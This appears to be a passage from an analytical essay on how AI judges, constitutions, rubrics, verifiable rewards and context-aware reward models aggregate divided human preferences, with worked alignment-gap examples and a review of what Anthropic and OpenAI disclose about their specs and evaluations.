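Developers can also replace the annotators with a language model that applies written rules. In its announcement of a new constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that Claude uses the document to create training data, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a comparable document made up mostly of direct instructions to the model.

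If an AI judge applies one text consistently, the training data contain a single group. A policy can then match the judge's preferences exactly, so the minimum loss in Theorem 1 is zero, however divided the public is. But this loss is measured against the judge's preferences, not the users'. AI feedback can therefore reach zero loss and still leave a minority worse off than pooling human preferences would. In the two-group example, a judge with group 1's rewards would produce a model that gives group 2 a loss of 1.52 at β = 1, compared with 1.00 under pooling.

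Halpern and colleagues write in a footnote to their survey that constitutional methods face the same aggregation problem "one level up". Whoever drafts the rules has to combine many people's principles into one text, and someone or something must decide what happens when the principles conflict.

The judge model does some of that deciding. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people each ranked four answers to prompts where the ideal behaviour may be subjective. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI warns that the ranking depends on which model is used, because the Spec leaves room for interpretation, and that this model's earlier training on data related to human preferences probably influences how it interprets the Spec. Pooled human judgements can therefore affect the labels even when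 a model produces them.

The 80% is an average and could describe very different populations. Everyone might agree with the judge 80% of the time, or seven-eighths of people might agree 90% of the time and the rest only 10%. In the second case, a small group would reject nearly everything the judge favours. OpenAI found that the gaps clustered in political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. It also released the data, so other researchers can check whether the same people kept disagreeing.

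Model judges agree with one another more than people do. When Anthropic tested chatbots for political even-handedness in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same verdict as GPT-5 92% of the time and as Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar test agreed 85% of the time. Consistent labels are easier to learn from, but two models with similar training may share a slant, so their agreement isn't evidence that the people who disagreed were careless.

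### Rubrics

A rubric-based reward is a list of criteria with weights. A judge model scores the response on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum

r(x, y) = Σ w_k · c_k(x, y)

A weighted sum of rubric scores is the linear reward of Theorem 1, with the rubric's weights as φ. But if the developer sets the weights directly instead of fitting them to pooled comparisons, Lemma 1 does not apply.

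Rubrics have an advantage here because they allow the groups' weights to be averaged directly, without a logistic curve between the weights and the reward. Suppose group 1 gives detail a weight of 3 and brevity a weight of 1, and group 2 does the reverse. As in the two-group example, a detailed answer then beats a brief one by 2 for group 1 and loses by 2 for group 2. Averaging the weights 80:20 gives 2.6 for detail and 1.4 for brevity. The difference, 1.2, is exactly the mean gap that pooled comparisons fail to recover. Anyone who can see the rubric can also challenge it. However, group 2 still loses 1.12 at β = 1 because it shares a policy with group 1.

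Averaging people's weights assumes that they use a common scale, which raises the old problem of comparing strengths of preference between people. The list of criteria matters as much as the weights, since any criterion missing from it gets a weight of zero. Participants in the *Collective alignment* study scored ready-made rubrics and also wrote their own, and OpenAI used both in drafting changes to the Model Spec.

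The balance between criteria isn't always explicit. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "decision rubrics" for grey areas. For example, a model acting on a user's behalf should weigh avoiding irreversible actions and bad surprises against finishing the task quickly. OpenAI says no single mechanical rule settles such cases, which leaves the weighting to the model.

### Automatically checked answers

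The argument has little force in mathematics and code, where developers can reward a response when its final answer is right or its program passes the tests. If every group wants the correct answer to the same degree, all the groups have the same reward, so the distance between any two groups is zero, and so is every alignment gap. OpenAI makes a similar distinction when it says that intelligence can often substitute for detailed rules in domains with objective success criteria, but can't determine which trade-offs to make on questions of value.

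People can still disagree about qualities the check doesn't measure. Suppose the reference model solves a problem tersely 10% of the time, solves it with an explanation 30% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 0.1, the trained model is almost always correct, giving the terse solution about 25% of the time and the explained one about 75%. The ratio is still one to three because the optimal policy multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. The mix of styles therefore comes from the reference model, without anyone having compared the two solutions. If the developer adds a reward for readability learned from many people's comparisons, the pooling problem returns for that part of the reward.

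### Assistants that know who is asking

The prompt x in r(x, y) can include a system prompt, memories of earlier conversations or a stated persona. When it does, the argument's premise that the reward model has no information about the user no longer holds, and one reward function can score the same answer at +1 for one user and −1 for another.

This removes the obstacle only if people labelled differently depending on the context. For the two-group example, the table shows the reward gap in favour of A that training would learn under different ways of collecting comparisons.

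| How annotators compared the responses | Gap learned for a group 1 user | Gap learned for a group 2 user |
|---|---|---|
| Without seeing any context | +0.99 | +0.99 |
| With a user's profile in view, but judging by their own taste | +0.99 | +0.99 |
| Judging by the profile half the time and by their own taste otherwise | +1.42 | −0.31 |
| Always judging as the user in the profile would | +2 | −2 |

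In the second row, the developer assigned profiles to annotators at random. People still choose A 72.8% of the time whatever their profile, so the reward model correctly learns that profiles don't predict preferences. In the third row, the reward model learns which answer each group prefers but greatly underestimates how strongly group 2 prefers B. At β = 1, a group 2 user would get B 58% of the time instead of 88%.

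The first row is a little too pessimistic for a real language model, which has learned from its other training that a child needs simpler words than a chemist. But the preference labels don't reward it for applying this, and they may discourage it. Pitis and colleagues assume that an annotator guesses the user's intent from the prompt and judges by that guess, and they warn that training can build such guesses into the model. The safest labels for a given context come from people it describes, because annotators playing a retired farmer or a teenager record what they imagine that person would want.

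### What developers disclose about contested questions

OpenAI divides the Model Spec into hard rules, which users and outside developers cannot override, and defaults, which they can. A model may adapt its default tone and style to hints in the conversation, but it may depart from the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the AI policy writer Zvi Mowshowitz, lists presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum as a user-level rule. Users whose tastes differ from the majority's can therefore get the answers they prefer fairly easily, and users who want one side of a political argument can ask for it.

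Under Anthropic's policy for its own platforms, Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions and represent several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus. Anthropic puts instructions to do this in the system prompt and uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that fit written character traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. API customers may configure Claude to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy.

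Pooled comparisons might not have produced this behaviour. Suppose 60% of people take one side of a dispute and 40% the other, and each person values an answer on their own side at 1, a balanced answer at 0 and an answer on the opposing side at −1. The majority's answer wins 55% of comparisons with the balanced one and 58% with the minority's, so it ranks first under a pooled reward. It also has the highest average reward, at 0.2. The balanced answer gives the worse-off side 0 rather than −1, so Anthropic's policy is closer here to the MaxMin rule than to maximising average welfare. That may well be the right choice for politics, but Anthropic made it by writing down a trait, and doesn't explain in the post who chose the traits.

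Both companies give some information about whom they consulted. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The participants in *Collective alignment* lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all had to read English. OpenAI focused on the preferences they shared, adopting some of the resulting proposals and rejecting others. It left disagreement among participants to future research, acknowledging that sometimes "no single default will satisfy everyone". OpenAI put the changes into one set of defaults, though it raises the possibility of having several.

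Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback on the constitution. Its announcement doesn't describe a public vote or a method for weighing conflicting views. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that Anthropic also doesn't specify who is in charge of changing the document or who must approve changes.

Much less is public about the training data. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the share of rankings that come from people rather than Claude. OpenAI says that the Model Spec is not a complete account of its training, and that custom instructions and memory are product features outside the model the Spec describes. Outsiders therefore can't use the Spec to tell which row of the table applies to a chatbot with memory.

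Anthropic and OpenAI do publish tests of their models' behaviour. Anthropic has reported assessments of political bias for each of its models since February 2025, and in *Claude's constitution* it promises to be open about where Claude departs from Anthropic's intentions, for example in system cards (the reports that accompany new models). *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test suite for compliance with its Model Spec. These tests compare a model with its developer's target, whereas the alignment gap compares it with what a group of users would have chosen. A model could therefore follow the Model Spec perfectly and still have a large gap for people who reject some of the spec's defaults.
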